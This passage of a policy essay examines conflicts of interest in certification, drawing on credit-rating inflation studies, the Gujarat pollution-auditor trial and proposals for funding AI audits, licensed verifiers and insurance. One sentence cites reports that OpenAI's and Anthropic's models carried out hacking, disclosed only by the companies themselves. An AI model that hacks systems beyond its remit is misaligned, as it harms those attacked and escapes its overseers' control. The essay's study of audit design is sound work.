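For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, which created something close to an experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared both agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P also began charging issuers, Moody's grades were higher. Afterwards, S&P's grades rose until the gap disappeared. A general change in the economy can't explain this, because it would have moved both agencies' grades.

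When issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The increase lowered yields by roughly 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point), which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised ratings only on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This looks like favouritism, though the increases were modest.

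The comparison can't show which agency was right before 1974. S&P may have been too harsh, and *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues roughly this.

The 2014 study covers both agencies' switches to charging issuers. After each switch, the agency's optimism about a company was associated with higher later profits, and its ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of the agency that still charged investors. The proposed reason is that a paying client has a contract with the agency and shares information that it wouldn't give to an outsider.

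An agency may both learn more from its clients and flatter the ones that pay most. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, offers a way to separate the two effects. He found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better grades than otherwise similar companies. If the agency simply knew more good things about them, they should have defaulted less often, but they didn't. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they supplied. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds.

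Ownership can bias ratings even when no fee is paid. From 2001 to 2010 two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two had important investments more favourably than S&P did, and that the difference grew with the size and length of the investment. An AI lab with a stake in an applicant for its seal would have a more direct conflict of interest, because the lab itself would own the shares.

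Competition seems to have made matters worse. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry for most of its history, and reformers hoped that a third agency would keep them honest. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, which gained ground faster in some industries than in others. As Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and those grades matched market yields less closely and predicted default less well. Fitch may have grown fastest where standards were already slipping, so competition may not have caused the decline, but the pattern fits the theory that issuers with more agencies to choose from have more power over each one.

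*Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2004) provides the best evidence on the other side. Covitz and Harrison reasoned that an agency protecting a client would delay downgrading it, and that the bond's price would fall in the meantime. If agencies protected their most valuable clients, the market would therefore be less surprised when those clients were downgraded. They compared about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P with bond prices and concluded that the agencies mostly acted to protect their reputations.

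Covitz and Harrison studied when agencies change a grade, whereas Jiang and colleagues studied how high the initial grade is. An agency that keeps a failing company at a good grade will publicly look foolish within months, but one that sets the initial grade a fifth of a category too high will not. It seems likely that concern for reputation deters large, visible errors but does little to prevent small ones.

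Concern for its reputation can also make an agency too strict. After the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative, according to Dimitrov, Palia and Tang. The agencies had become more careful to avoid blame, without giving investors better information. A certifier that fears blame could likewise refuse sound products.

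### Mortgage securities before 2008

The worst failures were in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by pooling debts and selling slices of the pool. In the years before 2008, many of these debts were tied to home loans. Investors in the top slice are paid first and those in the bottom slice take the first losses, so a large slice can be graded AAA even if the debts are mediocre. A larger AAA slice is better for the bank, and the agency's grading determines how large it can be.

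Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs rated by one of the top agencies, comparing the AAA slice that the agency's own model supported with the slice the agency approved. The agency often approved a larger slice than the model supported, and these increases grew over time. CDOs that did badly in the model received larger increases. If the increases had reflected real knowledge that the model lacked, those CDOs should have held up, but the ones with the largest increases later suffered the most severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA.

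*The Credit Rating Crisis* reports that agencies downgraded AAA securities more than 11,000 times when the housing market turned. In November 2007 alone, they made over 2,000 downgrades of structured products, and 500 slices fell by more than ten notches. The paper also found that slices graded by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Ratings shopping would produce this pattern, because the bank may have asked for a second grade and not liked it.

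Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found evidence against that reading. In their data, AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated by only one. They also found that an agency adjusted its results upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They call this catering, meaning that the agencies matched each other's leniency so that the bank had no need to shop. A rule that makes applicants for a seal disclose every verdict discourages shopping but does little about catering, since every disclosed verdict would be a pass.

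Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that people blame issuer payment too much for bad ratings. Banks issued $509 billion of bonds backed by subprime loans (loans to risky borrowers) in 2006 but almost none after 2007, so S&P could no longer win new fees with generous ratings. In April 2008, UBS analysts named 292 of these bonds that they expected to lose principal, but S&P still rated 96 of them investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, S&P had investment-grade ratings on 39 of the 257 bonds that UBS expected to lose everything, and all 257 did.

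Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill because decades of issuer-pays had given the agency no reason to become good at its work. He probably overstates this when he says that nothing else can explain the ratings, since S&P still earned fees from other issuers and every downgrade was an admission that the original grade had been wrong. He also relies on forecasts from his own reports. But he seems right that removing the bad incentive doesn't create competence, and this applies to a certifier whose staff have spent years approving what a model's audit found.

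### When investors pay

The obvious reform is to make investors pay again. It assumes that investors want accurate grades, and often they want high ones.

Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A high yield usually means that the market considers a bond risky, and a fund or insurer whose rules favour highly rated bonds would like that bond to have a better rating.

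Private letter ratings are a more recent and much larger example. Only the party that pays for such a rating, and anyone it chooses to tell, can see it. Many of the payers are US life insurers, which must hold capital in reserve against each bond they own, in an amount that depends on its grade. The old rules sorted bonds into six groups, so an AAA bond needed as much capital as an A- bond. In 2021 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, moved to a twenty-step scale to match capital more closely to risk. The change also gave insurers a reason to care about every notch.

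Drexler and Polacek, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, report that life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025. The insurers that the reform affected most increased their holdings the most, which is hard to explain if the purpose of private ratings was to protect confidential information. Privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted at 0.43% a year, against 0.09% for publicly rated ones. Holding other bond features constant, they estimate that private ratings were inflated by about one notch overall and three notches among investment-grade bonds. They found no difference below investment grade. Their sample had only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds, so the exact multiples may change with more data.

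Drexler and Polacek found that private ratings no longer predicted extra defaults when they compared bonds with the same yield. Traders had evidently already priced in the inflated ratings, while the capital rules treated the grades as accurate. Privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than similar public ones, but part of that gap compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so estimating ratings inflation from yields alone will overstate it.

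Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* that private ratings were inflated even when they compared bonds from the same issuer. This makes the inflation harder to explain by differences between companies. Three professors at Columbia Business School reached a similar conclusion and estimated that life insurers may need up to $4.5 billion more capital each year, according to Institutional Investor. KBRA, a rating agency that issues private ratings itself, questioned how the professors measured risk and interpreted the results in its reply, *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing*.

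Regulators have found it hard to act on such evidence. The NAIC once reviewed 109 securities that its own staff had graded and that later received private ratings. The private ratings were three notches higher on average. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew its report on the review for more editing and has not published an update, according to The Royal Gazette. Since January 2026, regulators have been able to contest individual ratings.

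### Whether AI seals would go the same way

Regulation created some of the most willing customers for inflated ratings. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation can keep ratings sound even when issuers pay, and put much of the blame for inflation on regulators' reliance on ratings. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, had already compared bond ratings with marks such as the UL symbol on electrical goods and asked how much of the difference came from the law. No comparable rule seems to make an AI seal valuable today. A customer who chooses invoicing software because of its seal wants the seal to be right, which gives AI seals an advantage over bond ratings.

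The advantage would shrink as soon as companies started to require the seal. Many already require SOC 2 reports from their suppliers. A purchasing manager who needs a seal on file to close a deal is in the same position as the life insurers, and a lenient seal is enough. So the designer of a seal should watch for buyers who ask whether a product has the seal but never ask to see the report.

Bond investors also had protection that software buyers lack. Many were professionals who could compare a grade with a market price, and the traders who bought privately rated bonds recognized that the ratings were inflated. An invoicing program has no traded price that falls when experts begin to doubt its security. Its customers are mostly small firms that will trust a famous lab's name, and in Bolton and colleagues' model, trusting buyers make inflated ratings profitable.

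A certifier that issues seals is probably under less pressure from any one client than the agencies that rated CDOs, because it can have many more clients. A handful of investment banks arranged most CDOs, and an agency that annoyed one of them could lose a large part of its structured-finance business. The invoicing firm is one of thousands of possible applicants, and the certifier would lose $20,000 a year by refusing it. A certifier with many small clients is closer to an agency rating ordinary corporate bonds, where Covitz and Harrison found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

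This could change if intermediaries brought in the applicants. A compliance consultancy that sent one certifier 200 firms a year would control $4 million of the certifier's margin, and could quietly ask for a more lenient reviewer. Evaluators of AI models are already in this position, because only a few labs build leading models. If Gray Swan or Apollo Research offered a seal for such models, any lab they refused would be one of a few very large customers, much as with CDOs.

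The model of Mathis and colleagues suggests that a lab would be stricter than a specialist, because a lab earns nearly all its money from its AI models and would earn little from seals, while a specialist sells only certificates. But in that model the agency's other income depends on the same reputation, so a scandal over complex products would also lose it the corporate business. It isn't clear that a lab's income works like this. Few companies would stop using a lab's AI model to write code because an invoicing program with its seal leaked bank details. If so, the lab's other income gives it no reason to be strict, and its seals could be as lax as a specialist's. If a lab granted seals mainly to please its AI customers, its other income would give it a reason to be lenient.

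Shopping for a favorable result would probably be easier with AI seals than it was with bond ratings. Security reviewers disagree about software at least as much as agencies disagreed about CDOs, and an AI audit can give different results when the same model examines the same code twice. If each honest audit independently has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an invoicing program that leaks data, a seller that asks three certifiers has a 27% chance of getting at least one pass, and one that asks ten has a 65% chance. Hiring ten human auditors would cost too much for most small firms, but ten runs of a model might not. A seller that repairs its program between runs deserves a better result, but a certifier can distinguish a repair from a repeat audit of unchanged code only if it records every attempt and compares the versions.

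The disclosure that Bolton and colleagues propose would have to cover every certifier, because one certifier's records don't show what the others refused to certify. Few firms grant AI seals for now, which limits shopping for a lenient certifier more than any rule does. Fitch's growth suggests that such shopping will become easier as more certifiers enter the market, and that buyers shouldn't take a large number of certifiers as a sign of quality.

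The last and most serious difference is that nobody records failures of software that carries a seal the way bond defaults are recorded. A missed bond payment has a date and an amount, and creditors complain loudly. S&P Global publishes yearly counts of defaults and names each US company that defaulted, with the reason and the debt involved. Every study described above depended on records like these, on market prices, or on a second rating of the same bond. A software breach may go undetected for years, and news coverage seldom connects it to a certifier.

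Even with good records, most investors learned that the AAA standard had weakened only when the housing market collapsed. An AI seal could weaken as much without anyone being able to measure it. To repeat the test that Jiang and colleagues ran, an economist would need records of both passes and refusals from two certifiers that had judged the same products, and a date on which one of the certifiers changed who paid it.

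## Choosing who pays the auditor and who picks it

Bond issuers both pick and pay their rating agencies, so they can take their fees to a more lenient agency. The designer of a seal can change who pays the auditor without changing who picks it, or the reverse. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, treat payment and selection as separate features when they compare audit systems. They note that public agencies inspect US nursing homes while private firms check children's toys, and that whether the auditor is public or private usually determines whether the inspected party pays.

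In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of letting the audited company pay and list the alternatives: insurers, a pool of money run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, a levy on the industry, or some mixture. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves the most attention, but they recommend no model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. That seems fair, though some of their backers have a stake in the answer. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists AIUC and Fathom among the funders of Averi, where Brundage works. AIUC would gain if insurers paid for audits, and Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers.

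For most certificates, the applicant picks and pays the auditor. This requires no law or new institution, and the applicant can choose an auditor who understands its technology and whom it trusts with its code. But it also lets the auditor sell the applicant other services. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit put the consulting fees at risk as well as the audit fee.

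### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these arrangements comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original rules, the plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running.

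In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that plants, auditors and the regulator all said the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At the average price plants reported, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

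The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the old one. In the new system, each plant had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this kind, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.

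In the second year, auditors' pay began to depend on their accuracy, which the researchers measured by comparing each auditor's readings with those of the colleges. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

To check auditors under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants that were still in it, without warning the auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the dust limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19% in that range.

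The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of plants in that convenient band for dust, while the colleges found 14% there. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups and found that average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research centre behind the trial. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's response to violations probably explains this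 pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports changed behaviour where plants expected someone to act on them, and a seal would likewise need buyers who act on it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They can't say which part of the package made the difference, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But they had good reasons to expect the parts to depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins clients, whatever the repeat visits show. If nobody repeats the readings,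 an auditor can pocket the higher fee and invent the numbers. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

Before the trial, nobody could say how much false reporting resulted from letting companies hire their own auditors, or how much of it a reform could remove. The direction of the result is unsurprising, and an Indian blogger, gulzar05 (2015), doubted that it took a long and expensive experiment to show that independent auditors do better. He called the old system a straw man, noting that some states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. But the old system looks a lot like the way a software company buys a SOC 2 report today.

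Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor without input from the plant or the regulator, and the plant pays a fixed price. The trial tested payment from a central pool, so it doesn't show whether this cheaper version works as well.

### What a software seal could copy

Random assignment is the easiest part to copy. Suppose ten auditors share the work for one seal and the scheme assigns applicants by lottery. If the invoicing firm leaves the scheme because one auditor refused it a seal, the loss of $20,000 a year is spread across all ten, about $2,000 each. If the firm stays, nobody loses anything. With $5 million of damage at stake, the chance of blame above which refusing is the better choice drops from 0.4% to 0.04%.

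Repeat checks are affordable too. If an audit costs $30,000 and the scheme repeats one in five, the checks add an average of $6,000 per applicant, which a $50,000 fee can cover with $14,000 to spare. Software is easier to recheck than a factory whose emissions change from week to week, in the respect that a certifier can freeze one version of a program and have a second auditor examine the same code.

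Paying for accuracy needs more care in security audits than in pollution audits, because a pollution reading is a single number, while a security audit produces a list of flaws, and two competent auditors will find different ones. A fair bonus would have to depend on how many serious flaws an auditor missed over many audits, since one audit is weak evidence of accuracy. A bonus for each flaw reported would encourage auditors to pad their reports. The second check should use a different AI model or human experts, because two runs of one model are likely to miss some of the same flaws.

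These arrangements are hard to apply to a lab-branded seal. If the lab's own model performs every audit and the lab's staff make the decisions, there is no outside auditor to assign. The lab could license several outside firms to do both jobs, which would remove much of the pressure on the individual auditor. But the lab would still own the brand and earn more when more products carried it, so it would have a reason to want lenient audits. If it sets the auditors' fees or renews their licences, it can pass that incentive on to them.

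Buyers and designers can look for two symptoms that Gujarat's old system showed, which are fees below the cost of doing the work and a large number of results that barely pass. An honest certifier would report so many narrow passes only if the products really clustered just inside the limit.

A Gujarat plant that refused to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, but a firm seeking a voluntary seal can walk away and try another one. The US faced this problem when it considered assigning credit ratings.

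### The board that would have assigned credit ratings

In May 2010 the Senate passed a plan by Senator Al Franken of Minnesota for a board to pick the agency that gave a structured product, such as a CDO, its first rating. The issuer would still have paid the agency. The final Dodd-Frank Act was weaker. Under the U.S. Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*, the Securities and Exchange Commission had to study the conflicts of interest and whether such a system was feasible. It then had to set up the Senate's version unless it found an alternative that served investors better, as the law firm Chapman explains.

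In December 2012, the SEC's staff reported several doubts about assigning rating agencies. An issuer could hire more agencies and publish their grades beside the assigned one, so ratings shopping would continue. Some agencies might refuse to take part, and even if most joined, the market might not change. The report compared assignment with two alternatives, which another law firm, Orrick, summarises as new ways of paying agencies and changes to the existing Rule 17g-5. That rule makes the information behind a rating available to agencies the issuer didn't hire, so that they can publish their own ratings.

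The SEC staff recommended a roundtable. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) describes the report as a call for more research before any decision. The SEC never set up the board. Issuers still typically paid for ratings in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and the three agencies with the most to lose from a lottery took 91% of the industry's revenue.

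Assignment can still help, though the objection about shopping is a good one. An investor who sees an assigned grade of A next to two purchased grades of AAA learns something useful. Assignment fails if investors ignore the difference, or if a rule lets them use whichever grade suits them. A seal scheme could address the objection by publishing every assigned verdict, including refusals, so that a product carrying some other seal after a refusal would at least look odd. The designers of any future law might also note that the Franken plan ended with the regulator still studying the issue, after Congress had told it to act unless it could think of something better.

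### A levy on the industry

Under a levy, the applicant does not pay its auditor directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, about $10 million to $50 million for each company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies after a set period. An assessor could then report bad results without losing its income, because the company it assessed would have no say over its next contract.

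The weak point of Koivula and Tlaie's proposal is the source of the money. They want the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, to bring in the founding members and supply the first funds. If five labs each paid $30 million and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget, and its managers would know this when they chose the next assessor. A legally required levy avoids this problem, though companies would then lobby over the rate and who runs the fund.

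The same doubt applies to the industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026. A month later, Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argued for verifiers outside the labs and against an industry-run body. They pointed out that the public had learned of recent hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies chose to disclose it. Freedman runs Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea behind its model, so they were defending a rival plan.

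A standards body can be funded by industry without being controlled by it. One with compulsory contributions and outside directors could be stricter than a private verifier that competes for clients. But Freedman and Hadfield's objection holds if members can withhold their money or outvote the directors.

For ordinary software, a levy would raise enough money but would be hard to collect. Suppose 2,000 makers of business software each earn $3 million a year and pay 0.5% of it. That yields $30 million, enough for 1,000 audits at $30,000 each, or one per product every two years. But only a government could make them all pay, and many of the audits would go to firms that never wanted a seal. A voluntary scheme can get part of the benefit by charging every applicant the same non-refundable fee and paying auditors from the pooled fees.

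### When buyers pay

Buyers have the best reasons to want an honest verdict, but most can't afford one. A customer who spends $1,000 a year on invoicing software won't spend $50,000 to find out whether it leaks data. Fifty customers could split the bill, but each would rather let the others pay and then hear the result, much as investors once shared ratings manuals. A seal makes this worse because it is meant to be public, so buyers who paid nothing can read it as easily as those who paid.

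Having the buyer pay for the audit suits large customers, such as a bank that commissions one before signing a contract. The bank picks the auditor, and the seller can't pressure the auditor by withholding a fee. But the seller can still refuse to show its code, and probably will for all but its biggest customers. The bank also has no reason to publish what it found, so a small firm considering the same product learns nothing from the audit.

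This arrangement creates a conflict of interest within the buying organization, because a department that has already chosen a product wants the audit to go well. Life insurers similarly wanted flattering private ratings.

### When the state pays

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked at nine audit systems in high-risk industries, mostly in the US. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, risks were uncertain and outsiders could be seriously harmed. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that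 require access to a model's internals. They would leave most other audits to private firms under public oversight, possibly with the state appointing the firms from a pool. They would fund the system with a mixture of public money and industry fees. Their study doesn't measure which of the nine systems work best.

A state auditor has no clients to lose, but it competes with the labs for experts. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the EU or US might need hundreds of staff. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but they doubt that governments can match private salaries.

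When a regulator lacks expertise, it may hand the work back to the company it regulates. The US aviation regulator kept its formal power to pick auditors and judge the aircraft, but Boeing came to certify 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX itself. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39% reported undue pressure from management in internal surveys. Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

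Governments also have conflicts of interest, since they buy a great deal of AI and usually want their national companies to succeed. A minister may therefore pressure a public auditor, much as a client may pressure a private one. Public funding is unlikely for the invoicing firm's audit, because taxpayers have little reason to fund a small company's marketing. A government could more plausibly run the lottery that assigns auditors, which costs far less than performing the audits.

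### Licensed verifiers and the bills of 2026

Several American bills give the state a smaller role than that. Government would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that compete to check whether developers meet them. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies opt in to earn a "trusted signal" and clearer legal standing, so the result is much like a seal.

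The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes where the bills stood after the summer of 2026. In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. Unlike Fathom's opt-in version, it would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, failed. Virginia told a state commission to study the IVO model. Connecticut enacted a pilot in the spring that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

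The essay's objection is that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. Supporters can reply that a verifier needs its licence more than any one client and has to answer to the government. Evidence from Gujarat weakens that reply. Auditors there could lose their certification for false reporting, yet they falsely reported more than a quarter of readings. The regulator mostly skimmed the reports, so the threat of losing certification was weak, and auditors competed by charging little and being agreeable.

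Lawmakers could fix much of this without giving up private verifiers. The body that grants the licences could also assign verifiers to labs, which would be simple in a state with at most five verifiers. But a verifier would have to learn a new lab's systems each time its assignment changed. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. A law would also have to guarantee verifiers access to labs' models because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, evaluators may soften their findings to keep a lab's permission to test its next model.

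### When an insurer pays

The essay proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would still pick the insurer and pay the premium, but an insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay the claims. AIUC seems to bear little of any loss, so this pressure on it is weak. There is a precedent for making the inspector also the insurer. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection bodies, as Koivula and Tlaie recount.

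Insurers may even have better reasons to invest in safety than the firms they insure. Another post by the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbours. The owner has little reason to pay for that extra protection, but a company that insures the whole street benefits from it. Similarly, suppose 500 firms use the same open-source component, and fixing a flaw in it would cost $200,000 and save each firm $2,000 in expected losses. No firm would pay for the fix alone, but an insurer that covered all 500 would save $1 million in expected losses.

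However, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If no insurer sells the cover that a law requires, the law effectively bans the activity that needs it.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the retreat to insurers being unable to see which models their clients run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security, so insurers priced the risk without doing much to reduce it. This history counts against expecting insurers to become strict auditors on their own. Freedman and Hadfield draw the opposite lesson from the essay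 and want independent verification first, so that insurers have something to base a price on. The two plans would probably work better together, with the insurer choosing the verifier from the licensed list.

An insurer also has a financial interest only in the losses it covers. If the invoicing firm has a $1 million policy and a leak would cost its customers $10 million, the insurer has reason to prevent only the first tenth of the damage, and less if the customers would struggle to win in court. It also has no reason to share what it learns, since a rival insurer could use the findings to set its own prices. Buyers would need to know the policy's limit and exclusions before treating the insurer's willingness to sell it as evidence about the software.

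## Setting what the seal claims and the pass mark

Like an insurance policy, a seal needs a limit and a list of exclusions. Whoever pays the auditor, someone has to write down what the certifier is vouching for, then decide how good a product must be to qualify.

### A claim that someone could prove false

Many software companies write "secure" on their websites, a claim too vague for anyone to prove false. If the invoicing firm did so and then leaked its customers' bank details, it could say it had meant secure against ordinary attackers, or secure on the day it wrote the page.

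A claim becomes informative when it has enough detail for someone to catch the certifier out. The seal on the invoicing program could link to a statement like this invented one:

> On 14 October 2026 we examined the server code, web pages and mobile app of version 4.2.1 of the program, but not the payment provider it connects to. We looked for ways a person without a login, or another firm's customer, could read or change stored bank details. An AI model searched the full source code three times, and two people attacked a running copy for four days. We found seven such flaws. The seller fixed them all, and on 28 October we confirmed the fixes in version 4.2.2, the only version this seal covers. We know of no other such flaws in it.

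A customer could prove the certifier's claim false by showing that the auditors never saw the mobile app, or that one of the seven flaws still worked in version 4.2.2. The version number matters because the firm may release an update every week, and any update can introduce a new flaw. For a program that customers install, the certifier can publish a hash of the version it examined, a short code computed from the program's files that changes if anyone alters them. But most invoicing software runs on the seller's servers, so buyers have to trust the seller about which version is running.

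The list of threats an audit covers matters just as much. This audit covered strangers and other customers but not dishonest employees of the seller, and a buyer who worries about employees should know that.

Most of the statement describes what the auditors did, so a flaw a stranger finds next year wouldn't make it false. The certifier could claim instead that nobody without a login can read the bank details. One counterexample would disprove that, but no auditor can know it about a sizeable program. A workable compromise is a claim about all the sealed products together, for example that outsiders will find a serious flaw of this kind in fewer than 2% of them within a year. With 500 sealed products, that means fewer than 10 cases, and 25 would show the certifier was wrong.

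A claim can be precise and true but still not help the customer. For example, an audit of only the login page would support a detailed statement that is useless to a customer whose data leaks through the mobile app. Sellers have a reason to leave the weakest parts of their products out of a claim, and evidence from other fields suggests that they do. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on health care, education and finance. One of the best-known cases involves public report cards on heart surgeons. After these were introduced, some surgeons and hospitals seem to have operated on fewer very sick patients, which could raise their scores without any improvement in their surgery.

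The certifier can prevent this by fixing the scope itself. The US Cyber Trust Mark, a planned government label for internet-connected household devices, has such a rule, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. Under this rule, the product includes the device and any app, gateway or server that a customer needs for more than its basic features, but not outside components that the manufacturer doesn't control. So the maker of a security camera can't submit the camera without its app. A similar rule for the invoicing firm would cover everything a customer needs to send an invoice and get paid. AIUC-1 instead lets the seller set the scope.

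### Why a lone certifier might pass everyone

Once the claim is written, the certifier has to choose a pass mark. Economists have studied what pass mark a certifier would choose if it cared only about profit, with discouraging results.

Suppose that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a buyer who knew a product's quality would pay that amount for it. Sellers know the quality of their products, but buyers don't. The only certifier announces its rule and fee in advance and keeps to them, and its audits cost it nothing. Buyers assume that a product without the seal is worthless.

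If the certifier passes every applicant, a sealed product has an average quality of 0.5, so buyers pay 0.5 for it. A seller without the seal gets nothing, so every seller, including one with quality 0.01, will pay a fee of up to 0.5, and buyers learn nothing from the seal. The certifier charges 0.5 and takes everything that buyers pay.

A stricter certifier earns less. With a pass mark of *t*, buyers pay (1 + *t*) / 2 for a sealed product, the average quality of those that pass, and a share 1 − *t* of sellers buy the seal. The certifier's income per seller in the market is the product of the two, (1 − *t*²) / 2, which is highest when *t* is 0.

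| Certifier's policy | Price of a sealed product | Sellers who buy the seal | Certifier's income per seller in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everyone | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Pass mark of 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.375 |
| Pass mark of 0.8 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.18 |
| Publish exact quality, fee of 0.5 | The product's own quality | 50% | 0.25 |

This is a simple case of a result in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999). In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture much of the value that trade creates.

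The minimal standard applies when some products do harm. If quality is spread evenly from −0.5 to 1, with negative values because a program that leaks bank details can do a customer more harm than good, passing everyone brings in 0.25 per seller, while failing everything below 0 brings in 0.33. A profit-seeking certifier would therefore refuse the harmful products and pass all the rest. That seal would be more useful than the bare example suggests, provided buyers understood that it ruled out only harmful products.

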